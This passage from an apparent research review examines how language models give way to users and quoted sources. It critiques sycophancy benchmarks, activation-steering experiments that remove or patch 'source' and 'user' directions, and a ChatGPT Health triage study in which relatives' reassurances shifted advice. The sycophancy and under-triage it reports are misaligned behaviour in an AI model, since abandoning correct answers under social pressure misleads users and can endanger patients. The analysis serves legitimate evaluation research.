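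Their results by type of pressure may not recover the distinction, because the templates also differ in wording. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell to 30 per cent after seven rounds of the user's own feedback, but only to 56 per cent after seven rounds of outside opinion. Haiku may have trusted the user more than other people, but the gap could also come from how the outside-opinion templates are worded. Five of the nine end in a question that invites correction, such as "Was I wrong?" or "Why would they think that?" Templates in which the user simply asserts the answer contain no such question, and with those Haiku's accuracy fell to 29 per cent.

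That difference in form could matter a lot. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same content as a question and as a claim. Sycophancy was close to zero for the questions and 24 percentage points higher for the claims. *TRUTH DECAY* also has no neutral follow-up, since every template names an answer, and its models ran with a good deal of randomness. We therefore cannot tell from its figures how much accuracy Haiku would have lost if someone had just asked the same question seven more times.

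Syco-Bench has a different flaw. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes one of the benchmark's tests as measuring how often a model sides with the user over a friend, and another as measuring how much it prefers the user's idea to someone else's. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, so a model that always sided with the friend would get a very low, and therefore good, score. Developers who trained against this measure alone might increase third-party deference without noticing.

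SycEval, another benchmark, uses scripted objections from the user. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that the script changes the timing and the strength of the objection at the same time. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, add that SycEval labels any change of answer as sycophancy, even a justified one. Batzner and colleagues say that "Are you sure?" tests in general do not separate sycophancy from ordinary lack of robustness. Adding a plain rerun and a neutral sentence as controls would help separate the two.

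### Faults that spoil the comparison

A test meant to vary only the speaker can easily vary the speaker's confidence too. In Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the user says "I believe the answer is" while the expert "says the answer is". Kumar and Chopra's main comparison is between a flat statement from a verified source and a statement from a user who is "pretty sure". Either difference could make the outside source look more persuasive than it is.

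On the scale of Dubois and colleagues' statistical model, sycophancy was 0.10 higher for convictions ("I am convinced") than for beliefs ("I believe"), and 0.22 higher when the claim began with "I" than when it began with "the user". A careless change in confidence might therefore have about half the effect of changing "the user" to "I". Kumar and Chopra avoided this problem in a later experiment by first naming the speaker and then quoting exactly the same claim. This format suits the breathlessness case well. The prompt can begin with "The speaker is my partner" or "The speaker is a lung specialist", followed each time by "It's only stress."

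The form of the reply also matters. Forced multiple choice leaves the model no room to hedge or ask the user a question, and researchers dispute how much this distorts results. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the balance between correct answers abandoned and wrong answers repaired depends on how much a model may write before it answers. Shapira and colleagues asked for only the option letter, so their rates may not hold for a chatbot that reasons for several paragraphs first. The tester should give the model the same length limit for every speaker.

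Free-form replies raise a different problem, because a person or program has to work out what each answer was. Kumar and Chopra's software could extract an answer from only 77 per cent of Gemini-3.1-Pro's replies, compared with more than 90 per cent for the other models, and their flip rates exclude the rest. If the excluded replies are mostly hedged, the flip rates miss cases where the opinion weakened the answer without replacing it. Graders should also check whether the advice changed and ignore the tone, given what Isley and colleagues found about courtesy and sycophancy scores.

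A large number of prompts can conceal a small number of cases. Dubois and colleagues made 440 prompts from 40 questions, with one question for each subtopic, and used hierarchical statistics to analyse them. A tester who counted the 440 as separate evidence would be far too confident. If *n* prompts come in groups of *m* versions of one question, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

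*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent prompts when the aim is to estimate an average rate. With 11 versions of each question and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the 440 are worth about 73. Comparing speakers on the same question avoids some of this loss, but the number of questions still limits how far the result applies to new ones. Twenty more versions of the breathlessness message would say nothing about chest pain.

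How testers pick cases can also distort a failure rate. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and, if a particular model failed on only one, kept that one. This makes the benchmark demanding and is reasonable for comparing models, but it would poorly estimate how often ordinary users meet the problem, since the selection favours failures.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Kumar and Chopra chose free-form answers partly because they suspected that a model might default to the correct answer on a standard multiple-choice question and ignore the source, which would hide the deference they wanted to measure. A lone exam question followed by "a friend thought the answer was B" is also unlike most of what users write. Pulipaka and colleagues started from real forum questions, had one model criticise each draft for realism, and had another check whether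 the user sounded human in the finished conversation. A tester could do the same for quoted voices by putting the partner's remark in the middle of a message, among details that a worried person would mention anyway. The neutral sentence would need to go in the same place so that the two versions look equally natural.

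## Checking whether deference to sources and agreement with users are one behaviour

Kumar and Chopra argue that following a quoted source and agreeing with a user are two separate behaviours. They base this partly on how often models follow each kind of speaker, and partly on experiments that change a model's internal values while it answers. If the two were one behaviour, a developer could measure either and train against both at once.

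### How often a "verified source" changes the answer

Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with two options, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In one version, a note before the question attributed the wrong option to "the verified source". This note made seven models switch to the wrong option on between 44.7 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 87.5 per cent (Grok-4.20) of the questions they answered correctly without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, switched on only 0.6 per cent.

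In another version, the user named the same wrong option after the question, with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". On a shared set of 1,024 questions, the source's note raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, and the user's claim raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source's note raised the rate by 34.5 points, and the user's claim lowered it slightly. Both models would do very well on a sycophancy test that used only the user's claim.

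The contrast is weaker in other models. In Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, the user's effect was 85 per cent as large as the source's. In OLMo-3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, it was 75 per cent, and the older OLMo-2 responded similarly to both cues. Gemini-3.1-Pro moved toward neither speaker.

Stronger notes generally had more effect. Gemma-4 got 10 per cent of questions wrong with no note, about 13 per cent wrong when "one source" suggested that the answer "might be" the wrong option, and about two-thirds wrong when the note mentioned a verified source. Both notes name the same option, so naming it cannot by itself explain the jump. But the weak note also hedges, so the two notes differ in how confident the claim is as well as in the standing of its source.

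Some of these flips could be justified, since a model should switch when a source is reliable enough. But the prompt gives no track record for the source and doesn't identify who did the verifying. The flip rates therefore measure how much the note influences each model, but not how much of that influence is excessive.

### How to fit a direction and remove it

Two models can follow sources and users equally often for different reasons. Kumar and Chopra looked for these reasons using activation directions. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. We can treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a line in that space along which the points tend to shift when one feature of the prompt changes.

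The procedure for the source direction has four steps:

1. Run the model on many questions with no note, record the activation at a chosen layer and position, and average the results. Call the average μ_N.
2. Do the same with the wrong answer attributed to the verified source. Call this average μ_S.
3. Subtract the first average from the second and scale the difference to length 1:

   v = (μ_S − μ_N) / ‖μ_S − μ_N‖

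4. While the model answers a new prompt, replace its activation h with

   h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The term h · v is how far the activation h extends along the direction v, and α is the fraction of that component to remove. At α = 1, nothing remains along v, so if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), h becomes (0, 4). If the model returns to the right answer after the removal, something along v was helping to produce the wrong one.

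Kumar and Chopra fitted a user direction in the same way, from prompts in which the user gives the wrong answer. They also fitted an assistant direction, the difference between a model in its usual assistant role and the same model playing other characters. This second direction is a control, because a model might follow sources as part of being a helpful assistant.

### Removing each direction from both kinds of prompt

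The main experiment removes each direction from source prompts and from user prompts. If the two behaviours were one, removing either direction should reduce both. The table gives the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
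| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo-2 | user | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2 | assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

The result is clearest for Qwen3.5. Before either removal, it followed the source on about 87 per cent of these prompts and the user on about 60 per cent, so proportional drops are a fairer comparison than percentage-point drops. Source removal eliminated about 80 per cent of its agreement with the source and 28 per cent of its agreement with the user. User removal eliminated about 12 per cent of its agreement with the source and 70 per cent of its agreement with the user.

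Source removal made GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, agree with users slightly more, so removal does not simply make a model more accurate. Removing the assistant direction changed no figure by more than 3 points in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS or OLMo-3.1.

OLMo-3.1 fits the argument less well than Kumar and Chopra suggest. They correctly point out that source removal affects source prompts more than user prompts, and that user removal does the opposite. But source removal reduced agreement with users by 37.2 points, at least as much as user removal did, so removing only the source direction would have dealt with both faults about equally well. The two behaviours separated more clearly in another run at an earlier layer, where OLMo-3.1 still gave the user's wrong answer 55.5 per cent of the time after source removal and 29.0 per cent after user removal. How separate they look in this model therefore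 depends on the layer at which one intervenes.

The test failed in OLMo-2. Removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with the source more than removing the source direction, so the test can't distinguish source deference from an assistant's general habits at that layer. The user direction had no effect on user prompts. Kumar and Chopra therefore leave OLMo-2 out of their causal claim.

### Changing only the attribution

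Removal is crude, since it deletes everything along a line, including whatever was there before anyone endorsed an answer. Kumar and Chopra therefore built a second intervention, the attribution patch. They averaged activations over the words of the cue and measured the shift from a neutral prompt, calling it *s* for the source and *u* for the user. Then they took the difference between the two shifts and subtracted whatever part of it lay along their average:

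m = (s + u)/2

d = (s − u) − (the part of s − u that lies along m)

Subtracting *d*, scaled to a fixed size, from the activation at the cue in a source prompt moves that activation toward what a user prompt would produce. Adding the same scaled vector in a user prompt moves the activation toward what a source prompt would produce. The prompt text stays the same in both cases.

If the model's answer depends on who it takes the speaker to be, patching source prompts toward the user should lower agreement with the wrong answer, and patching user prompts toward the source should raise it. Both happened in all three models tested. In GPT-OSS, agreement was initially 50.0 points higher with the source than with the user. The first patch lowered agreement by 30.5 points, and the second raised it by 32.0. The effects in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 were smaller, but so were the initial gaps, and the patch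 toward the user closed between 55 and 61 per cent of the gap in every model. Patching random parts of the prompt changed Qwen3.5's agreement by about half a point at most.

This is better evidence than the removals because Kumar and Chopra fixed the patch's layer and strength before testing it on 512 new questions. For many of their other experiments, they report the setting with the largest effect, which tends to exaggerate the effect's size.

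### Two directions that are almost the same

The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that the small difference between them accounts for the effect specific to each speaker. They call this an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared part.

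The GPT-OSS results fit this account less well. The cosine between the user and source directions is 0.995, so removing the user direction from a shift along the source direction leaves only √(1 − 0.995²), or about a tenth, of its length. Yet removing the user direction lowered agreement with the source by just 9.4 points. The remaining tenth may produce most of that agreement. Alternatively, removing the user direction and removing the source direction may have different side effects, since each also deletes the part of an ordinary activation that happened to lie along that direction. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

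Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They fitted directions for seven cues in five model families. One cue was a user's suggestion, and another was a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. The directions for those two cues were far from parallel, with cosines from −0.25 to 0.40. But correcting each bias with directions fitted to the other cues still gave much of the benefit of using its own. In Llama, a cue's own direction restored 29.2 per cent of flipped answers, another cue's direction restored 21.9 per cent, and a random direction restored 0.8 per cent.

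The difference probably comes from how each team built its directions. Kumar and Chopra subtracted prompts without an endorsement from prompts with one, so the presence of an endorsement dominates both directions. Gupta and colleagues used only prompts that contained the cue, and subtracted the cases where the model didn't follow it from the cases where it did. Cosines are therefore a poor guide to whether two behaviours are separate. Crossed interventions test this directly, and by that test the cues in Gupta's study overlap much more than sources and users do in Qwen3.5.

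The answer may also differ from model to model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies two kinds of user sycophancy, giving in on facts and giving in on opinions, and tests the internal direction for each kind on both. In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions were similar (cosine 0.84), and either one controlled both kinds about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were roughly at right angles, and each worked much better on its own kind. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by contrast, reports that unjustified agreement, praise and genuine agreement are separable across several model families.

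### Carrying the direction into a conversation

One experiment supports the idea that the two behaviours share a part. Kumar and Chopra fitted another direction, the authority direction, by averaging the shifts that correct and wrong source notes produce. They added it to models during dialogues from SYCON, a benchmark in which a user keeps asserting a false premise for five rounds. These dialogues contain no sources, but if the direction represents endorsement in general, adding it should still make models give way to the user.

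In GPT-OSS, the share of dialogues in which the model first rejected the premise and later accepted it rose from 39 to 91 per cent. In Qwen3.5 it rose from 45 to 63 per cent, or from 31 to 72 per cent according to a second AI judge. The increases in both OLMo models and Gemma-4 were small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the GPT-OSS increase may come from damage to the model rather than deference. In the one dialogue that Kumar and Chopra reproduce, the altered model begins by explaining the false premise and then falls into repetitive loops, and the judge marks any reply that fails to reject the premise as acceptance. The effect was also erratic, since a weaker dose at the same layer lowered the rate to 24.5 per cent.

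### Removing the authority direction as a remedy

Removing the authority direction on wrong-source prompts reduced agreement with the source in four of the five open models. Agreement fell most in Qwen3.5, from 42.7 to 5.2 per cent on trivia. It fell from 82.8 to 53.3 per cent in OLMo-2, from 83.4 to 64.0 in OLMo-3.1 and from 59.9 to 44.0 in GPT-OSS. The direction came from trivia questions, but removing it also helped on PIQA, a test of practical common sense. In a related experiment, removing the source direction cut agreement by 20 to 31 points when the false endorsement was in a system message or a retrieved document.

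The size of the benefit is uncertain outside Qwen3.5. On PIQA, GPT-OSS still followed the wrong source 73.0 per cent of the time in the main experiment, but only 7.0 per cent in a separate, later set of runs. Kumar and Chopra kept only summary figures from the later runs, so the gap is hard to explain. Their scoring software also counted some doubtful recoveries. When asked when Barack Obama was born, one model answered 1959, then added "Born in 1961" after an answer marker, and the software scored the reply as correct.

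Gemma-4 hardly changed, from 58.7 to 55.8 per cent, although it follows wrong sources as readily as the others. Its direction tracks whether a prompt contains an endorsement, and how strong it is, but doesn't control whether the model follows it. The decision may not depend on any single averaged direction. Kumar and Chopra cite work on medical authority in which activation differences for individual questions reproduced many flips, but the average of those differences had little effect.

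They also tried contrastive activation addition, a standard method against sycophancy that adds a multiple of a sycophancy direction to the activations. It cut agreement with wrong sources by 3 to 17 points and users' influence by at most 2.8 points. Because the method was weak even against users' influence, its results don't show that remedies for sycophancy carry over poorly to sources, and the crossed removals are the fairer comparison.

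Removing the authority direction caused no detectable loss on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, though the samples were so small that a drop of 6 points or more could have gone undetected. More seriously, Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the treated models still use correct information from a source. The direction combines correct and wrong endorsements, so removing it could easily reduce the use of correct information along with the flip rate.

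### First-person and third-person opinions

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. The seven small models they tested agreed with the user's wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average when the user introduced it with only "I believe the right answer is". Agreement fell in every model when they rewrote the opinion in the third person. They found that first-person wording produced 13.6 per cent more sycophancy on average.

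They also varied the speaker's stated expertise, from beginner to professor or leading researcher. When the user spoke in the first person, this made little difference, changing agreement by less than 5 points in six of the models and by about 7 in the other. They conclude that sycophancy is "opinion-driven, not authority-driven".

The study's own third-person results complicate that conclusion. When the speaker was someone other than the user, changing their expertise from beginner to advanced raised agreement from 23.5 to 34.1 per cent in Qwen2.5, from 23.9 to 35.3 in Llama-3.1, from 51.4 to 60.6 in OLMoE, and by 6 points in Mistral. These are the study's four instruction-trained models. In the other three, expertise made almost no difference or lowered agreement. So the instruction-trained models did give weight to expertise, but mainly when it belonged to a third party.

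Wang and colleagues also looked inside two of the models. They read off the answer that each layer would give if the model stopped there, and found that the user's option pulls ahead at about layer 19 of 32 in Llama. They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Copying from a prompt without the opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent, and copying in the opposite direction raised it to 47 per cent. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last one, where copying the activation is close to copying the answer, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the opinion took effect.

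They attribute the weak effect of expertise to models not representing it, because activations for the three levels overlap in a two-dimensional plot. But such a plot can hide differences in the thousands of other dimensions. The third-person results would also be hard to explain if the models could not represent expertise at all.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The findings are compatible because the two teams changed different things. Wang and colleagues compared "I believe" with "they believe", keeping the verb and stated expertise the same. Kumar and Chopra compared a user who claims expertise with a source that the prompt calls verified. The partner in the breathlessness case is unverified, so he is closer to Wang's third person, and we should not expect his opinion to have nearly as much effect as a "verified source" note.

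A larger study supports this reading. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of presenting a claim on 14 open models, using about 42,000 factual questions. Attributing a wrong answer to "an expert in this area", who was among the most persuasive speakers, cut average accuracy by 16 percentage points, from about 57 per cent. Changing the user's own stated expertise again had little effect, moving accuracy by no more than 2 points.

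Seo and colleagues also found that confidence matters a great deal, so the user's hedge, "pretty sure", could explain some of the source's advantage in Kumar and Chopra's main test.

Their reported-speech version partly addresses this objection by attributing the same unhedged claim to either a verified expert or the user. The table compares the source's lead over the user, in percentage points, in this version and in a direct version that keeps "pretty sure".

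| Model | Direct wording, hedged user | Reported speech, same claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 34.8 | 20.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 58.8 | 34.0 |

Matching the claims reduced the lead by about 42 per cent in each model. The hedge may account for much of that reduction, but the format is also less like ordinary writing, which may have contributed. More than half of the lead remained, so the hedge cannot explain all of it.

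But the speakers in this version are still unequal, because one is a "verified expert source" and the other is "the user", who no longer claims to be an expert. The remaining gap could reflect a preference for outside voices, for experts, or for anything labelled as verified. The attribution patch has the same limitation because it comes from the same kind of contrast. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the patch may change more than the speaker's identity.

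The order of the text is a smaller worry. The source's note comes before the question, and the user's claim comes after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of a prompt to the end made five models follow it more, by up to 9.9 points. If that applies here, the order favoured the user, and the source's true lead is larger than measured. But Kumar and Chopra found that moving the cue made little difference in reported speech.

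### Size and training

The models also differed in size. Wang's had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the open models in the later paper had 20 to 32 billion. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer evidence that this matters. For each question they measured the model's lead, meaning the log-odds of its own answer over the wrong one, and then how much of that lead a sentence took away:

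push = lead without the sentence − lead with it

An answer flips to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a model has a lead of 4, or odds of about 55 to 1 for its own answer. A push of 3 cuts the odds to less than 3 to 1, but the answer stays the same, so the push does not affect the flip rate. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining multiplied models' leads by 2 to 20, so a chatbot can have a low flip rate and still give a claim as much weight as it did before that training.

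Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the user generally had more influence than a professor, even when both "insisted" on the answer. In a comparison between a user's "I think the answer is" and a professor who "said" it, the user's advantage in the chat versions of Qwen2.5 fell from +0.25 in the smallest model to −1.8 in the largest, on the log-odds scale. At −1.8, the professor's statement changes the odds by about six times as much as the user's does. The hedge in "I think" was the same at every size, so it cannot easily explain the trend. Studies of small models would therefore tend to show more influence from users, and studies of larger models more influence from experts.

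Yao and colleagues' results suggest that models place users and sources on one scale of credibility, and that the more important division is between a claim in the prompt and an objection in conversation. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, already ranked speakers much as their chat versions did. In ten chosen comparisons (a professor over an unreliable stranger, for example), across five pairs of models and four sets of questions, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. Dropping an answer when the user later objects was mostly absent from base models and appeared with later training. This also suggests that deference to sources does not begin with training on approval.

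Gupta and colleagues and Yao and colleagues disagree about base models, and the disagreement is unresolved. Yao and colleagues found that base models flip more readily than chat models on a claim in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that, in four of five families, the base model flipped no more than 4 per cent as many answers as the chat version. Their comparison uses counts, so a base model that answered few questions correctly in that format would also have few answers to flip. But they give rates for OLMo-2, and its flip rate still rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent after the first stage of later training.

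None of the models Yao and colleagues tested handled bad sources properly. An endorsement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it should make the endorsed answer less likely. No endorsement in the study, including this stranger's, pushed a model away from the endorsed answer.

### The experiment that would settle it

The existing comparisons leave one important combination untested:

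| | No stated expertise | Stated expertise | Stated verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Wang and colleagues; Kumar and Chopra, reported speech | Wang and colleagues; Seo and colleagues; Kumar and Chopra, main test | none of these studies |
| Third party | Yao and colleagues, a stranger | Wang and colleagues; Seo and colleagues; Yao and colleagues, a professor | Kumar and Chopra |

A decisive experiment would test the same models on the same questions in all six cells. Every version would quote the same unhedged sentence in the same position. Verification would come from the same place for both speakers, such as a system message saying that the platform has checked the person's credentials. A second round would add "pretty sure" to every version to measure the effect of the hedge alone. Half of the opinions should be correct, so that the experiment measures uptake of correct opinions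 as well as flips. The models should include several sizes from one family.

If a fifth of the answers to 1,000 questions change between two versions, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a test of this size would usually detect a true gap of 5 points.

If verified users persuade models as much as verified third parties do, the effect that Kumar and Chopra found is mostly trust in claims of verification. If third parties are still more persuasive when both have the same credentials, models treat them differently because they are third parties.

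The internal tests could then separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of credentials. Researchers would fit one direction to the change of speaker, with credentials held equal, and another to the change of credentials, with the speaker held the same. They would then remove each direction from all six versions. Source deference and user agreement would count as separate mechanisms only if removing the speaker direction changed the gap between user and third party at every level of credentials. If only removing the credentials direction had an effect, the models would be using the same mechanism for both speakers and treating one of them as more credible.

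## Testing with relatives and friends who play symptoms down

In January 2026, two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it handles triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The team gave it written cases, and half of the prompts said that family or friends were playing the symptoms down. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reports that this remark changed the advice in borderline cases, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The study's own tables don't support the claim that a relative can persuade the chatbot not to recommend urgent care, although the figure has since circulated as evidence for it.

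### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, among them a swollen calf after a long flight and a new daily headache. Each scenario had two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, including or omitting the relative's remark, and including or omitting an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. This made 960 prompts, and ChatGPT Health answered each once, in a fresh conversation.

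It had to choose one of four levels:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians had set the correct levels from published guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half were clear cases, with one correct level, and half were edge cases, for which the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels, usually C or D. Advice below the lowest acceptable level counts as under-triage.

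The remark came right after the patient's age and gender, before any symptoms. The published template has only a bracketed field there, and the wording for each case is in the team's released data. Anyone reusing the prompts should check whether the relative gives a reason, because "she had exactly this last year" contains more evidence than "it's nothing".

This design cannot distinguish third-party deference from similar effects. The relative's view is the first opinion in the prompt, so any effect could be anchoring, which is what the researchers call it. The patient doesn't play down her own symptoms in any of the variants, so the effect of the relative's opinion can't be compared with the effect of her own. The prompt also tells ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions, so it can't ask what the relative saw, which would be the most useful reply to a second-hand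 opinion.

### Taking the odds ratio apart

The 11.7 figure applies only to edge cases and measures "shifts". Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that a shift is any difference from the case's baseline answer, which ChatGPT Health gave when the prompt contained none of the added details. The table shows the counts for edge cases and for the clear cases that needed level C or D.

| | With the remark | Without the remark |
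|---|---|---|
| Edge cases: answer differs from baseline | 32 of 240 (13.3%) | 8 of 240 (3.3%) |
| Clear cases: under-triage | 15 of 112 (13.4%) | 20 of 112 (17.9%) |

In edge cases, the remark raised the rate of changed answers by 10 percentage points, making changes four times as common. The crude odds ratio is about 4.5. The odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a mixed model, which compares the odds within each case, and the large difference between the two ratios suggests that a few cases produced most of the changes. Each edge case has only eight answers with the remark, so as few as four of the 30 cases could account for all 32 changes. The mixed model's estimate also has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 3.7 to 36.6.

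The 240 answers without the remark seem to include the 30 baseline answers, which can't differ from themselves. Excluding them leaves 8 changes in 210 answers, or 3.8 per cent, and lowers the crude odds ratio to about 3.9, which slightly weakens the headline result.

The remark probably still has some effect. Prompts without it varied in race, gender and obstacles, but their answers rarely changed, so they are a rough substitute for rerunning the same prompt. The sentence about obstacles is also a rough check on whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. Answers changed in 23 of 240 edge-case prompts with that sentence and 17 of 240 without it, a difference of 2.5 percentage points that could easily be chance. The sentence isn't a proper control, because it comes after the symptoms and gives the patient a reason to stay away from a doctor.

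The direction of the changes is a bigger problem for the headline. Only 21 of the 40 changes went toward less urgent care, and 19 went toward more urgent care. Those 40 include 8 changes without the remark, and the researchers did not report direction separately for the two groups. Anywhere from 13 to 21 of the 32 changes with the remark could therefore have gone toward less urgent care, depending on how many of the 8 did. If it was 13, the remark would have raised the urgency more often than it lowered it.

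That split may understate any downward effect on the advice. If an edge case had acceptable levels C and D and a baseline answer of C, its advice could go down only by leaving the acceptable range. Also, one reviewer described the added statements as "false reassurance/alarm", although the abstract mentions only relatives and friends who minimised symptoms. If some of the statements were alarming, a few of the upward changes would be expected.

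Almost none of the changes led to advice the physicians considered unsafe. Of the 480 edge-case answers, with and without the remark, 3 fell below the safe minimum. The typical change was between "go now" and "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" in a case where the physicians accepted either.

It is hard to call that deference. Edge cases are close to the threshold for urgent care, so some of the downward changes may have been reasonable, like the one in the earlier example that started at 6 per cent. The upward changes are harder to defend, since a relative's reassurance is no reason to treat a patient as more urgent. The edge cases show most clearly that ChatGPT Health's borderline advice was easy to change.

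### Did the remark cause missed emergencies?

Clear cases are a better test of deference, because a relative's opinion should not change the triage level in them. ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly fewer clear cases with the remark than without it. The mixed model gives an odds ratio of 0.31, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.30. This interval is compatible with no effect and very hard to reconcile with a large increase in under-triage.

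Of the 35 failures in that comparison, 33 came from the two scenarios that needed the emergency department, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The other two came from cases that needed level C. ChatGPT Health therefore missed 13 to 15 of the 32 emergencies that came with the remark, and 18 to 20 of the 32 without it.

The team later added four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta), each in the same 16 variants. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 patients to the emergency department, including the 64 whose relatives or friends had played the symptoms down.

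Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that strong clinical signals outweigh the remark in clear cases, while in uncertain cases the remark can affect the answer. This fits the textbook emergencies but not the asthma case, where ChatGPT Health gave the wrong level in 28 of 32 answers, so a remark could hardly make the results worse. Results for ketoacidosis could have worsened, since only 5 of 32 answers were wrong, but one scenario can't support a general rule about clear cases. A reviewer raised a related objection to the whole design, that 960 prompts built from so few cases are not 960 separate tests.

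### How the figure was retold

The published abstract puts the odds ratio next to the statement that most shifts were toward less urgent care, and several later accounts merge the two. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, write that when a family member dismissed the symptoms, ChatGPT Health moved to lower urgency with an odds ratio of 11.7. Their benchmark reuses the cases but leaves out the relatives' remarks, so it can't confirm the figure. Epocrates' summary for clinicians, *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, describes the result the same way. *A Single Sentence from a Family Member Shifted an AI Diagnosis 12x*, on rzem.guru, turns the odds ratio into a multiple and applies it to diagnosis instead of urgency.

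These accounts usually appear beside the study's other headline finding, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies. The 52 per cent comes from clear cases, where a relative's remark had no significant effect, while the 11.7 comes from edge cases. A reader who sees the two figures together will naturally but mistakenly conclude that the remark makes a missed emergency about twelve times as likely.

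The 52 per cent figure has also been exaggerated. According to the subtitle of You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, more than half of the emergency patients were "told to stay home". In all 33 missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health actually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, though that delay could still be fatal in ketoacidosis.

### The dispute over forced answers

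OpenAI objected to the test as a whole. According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, a spokesperson welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the model is continuously updated. The reviewers had also doubted that real patients write such prompts. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete cases probably make the test easier than real use, but conceded that only messages from real users could show this.

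The most detailed criticism is by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first version, from March 2026, they attributed the failures to the format, particularly the requirement to answer with a single letter. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 advised emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in either format.

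A later revision narrows the claim. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 original cases, in several formats and without any remarks or obstacles. An independent clinician checked that the rewritten, patient-style messages kept the original facts and urgency.

| Format | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
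| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

On the original cases, free answers did slightly worse overall and much worse on emergencies. But every free answer scored as a missed emergency told the patient to get care the same day. The four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the AI judges that converted the answers into letters put "today" at level C. Many of the free answers also depended on the patient checking something or reporting back, and a single exchange doesn't allow for follow-up.

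The forced letter lowered one model's score from 100 per cent to zero on one asthma case, but on the original cases it helped slightly, if anything. It therefore doesn't explain missed emergencies in general. A criticism that holds up better is that a failure rate from a single format is weak evidence about real use.

The dispute matters less for the relative's remark, because the prompts with and without it used the same format. The format alone cannot create a difference between them, though it could change the size of one. A score based only on the letter would also miss any false balance in the explanation.

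### The same remark on other systems

Before the larger replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of two of the original cases, the symptoms-only versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios, on two other models. The table shows how often each system advised emergency care, which was the correct level for every prompt. ChatGPT Health's figures come from its released answers to the same prompts.

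| System | Asthma, no remark | Asthma, remark | Ketoacidosis, no remark | Ketoacidosis, remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
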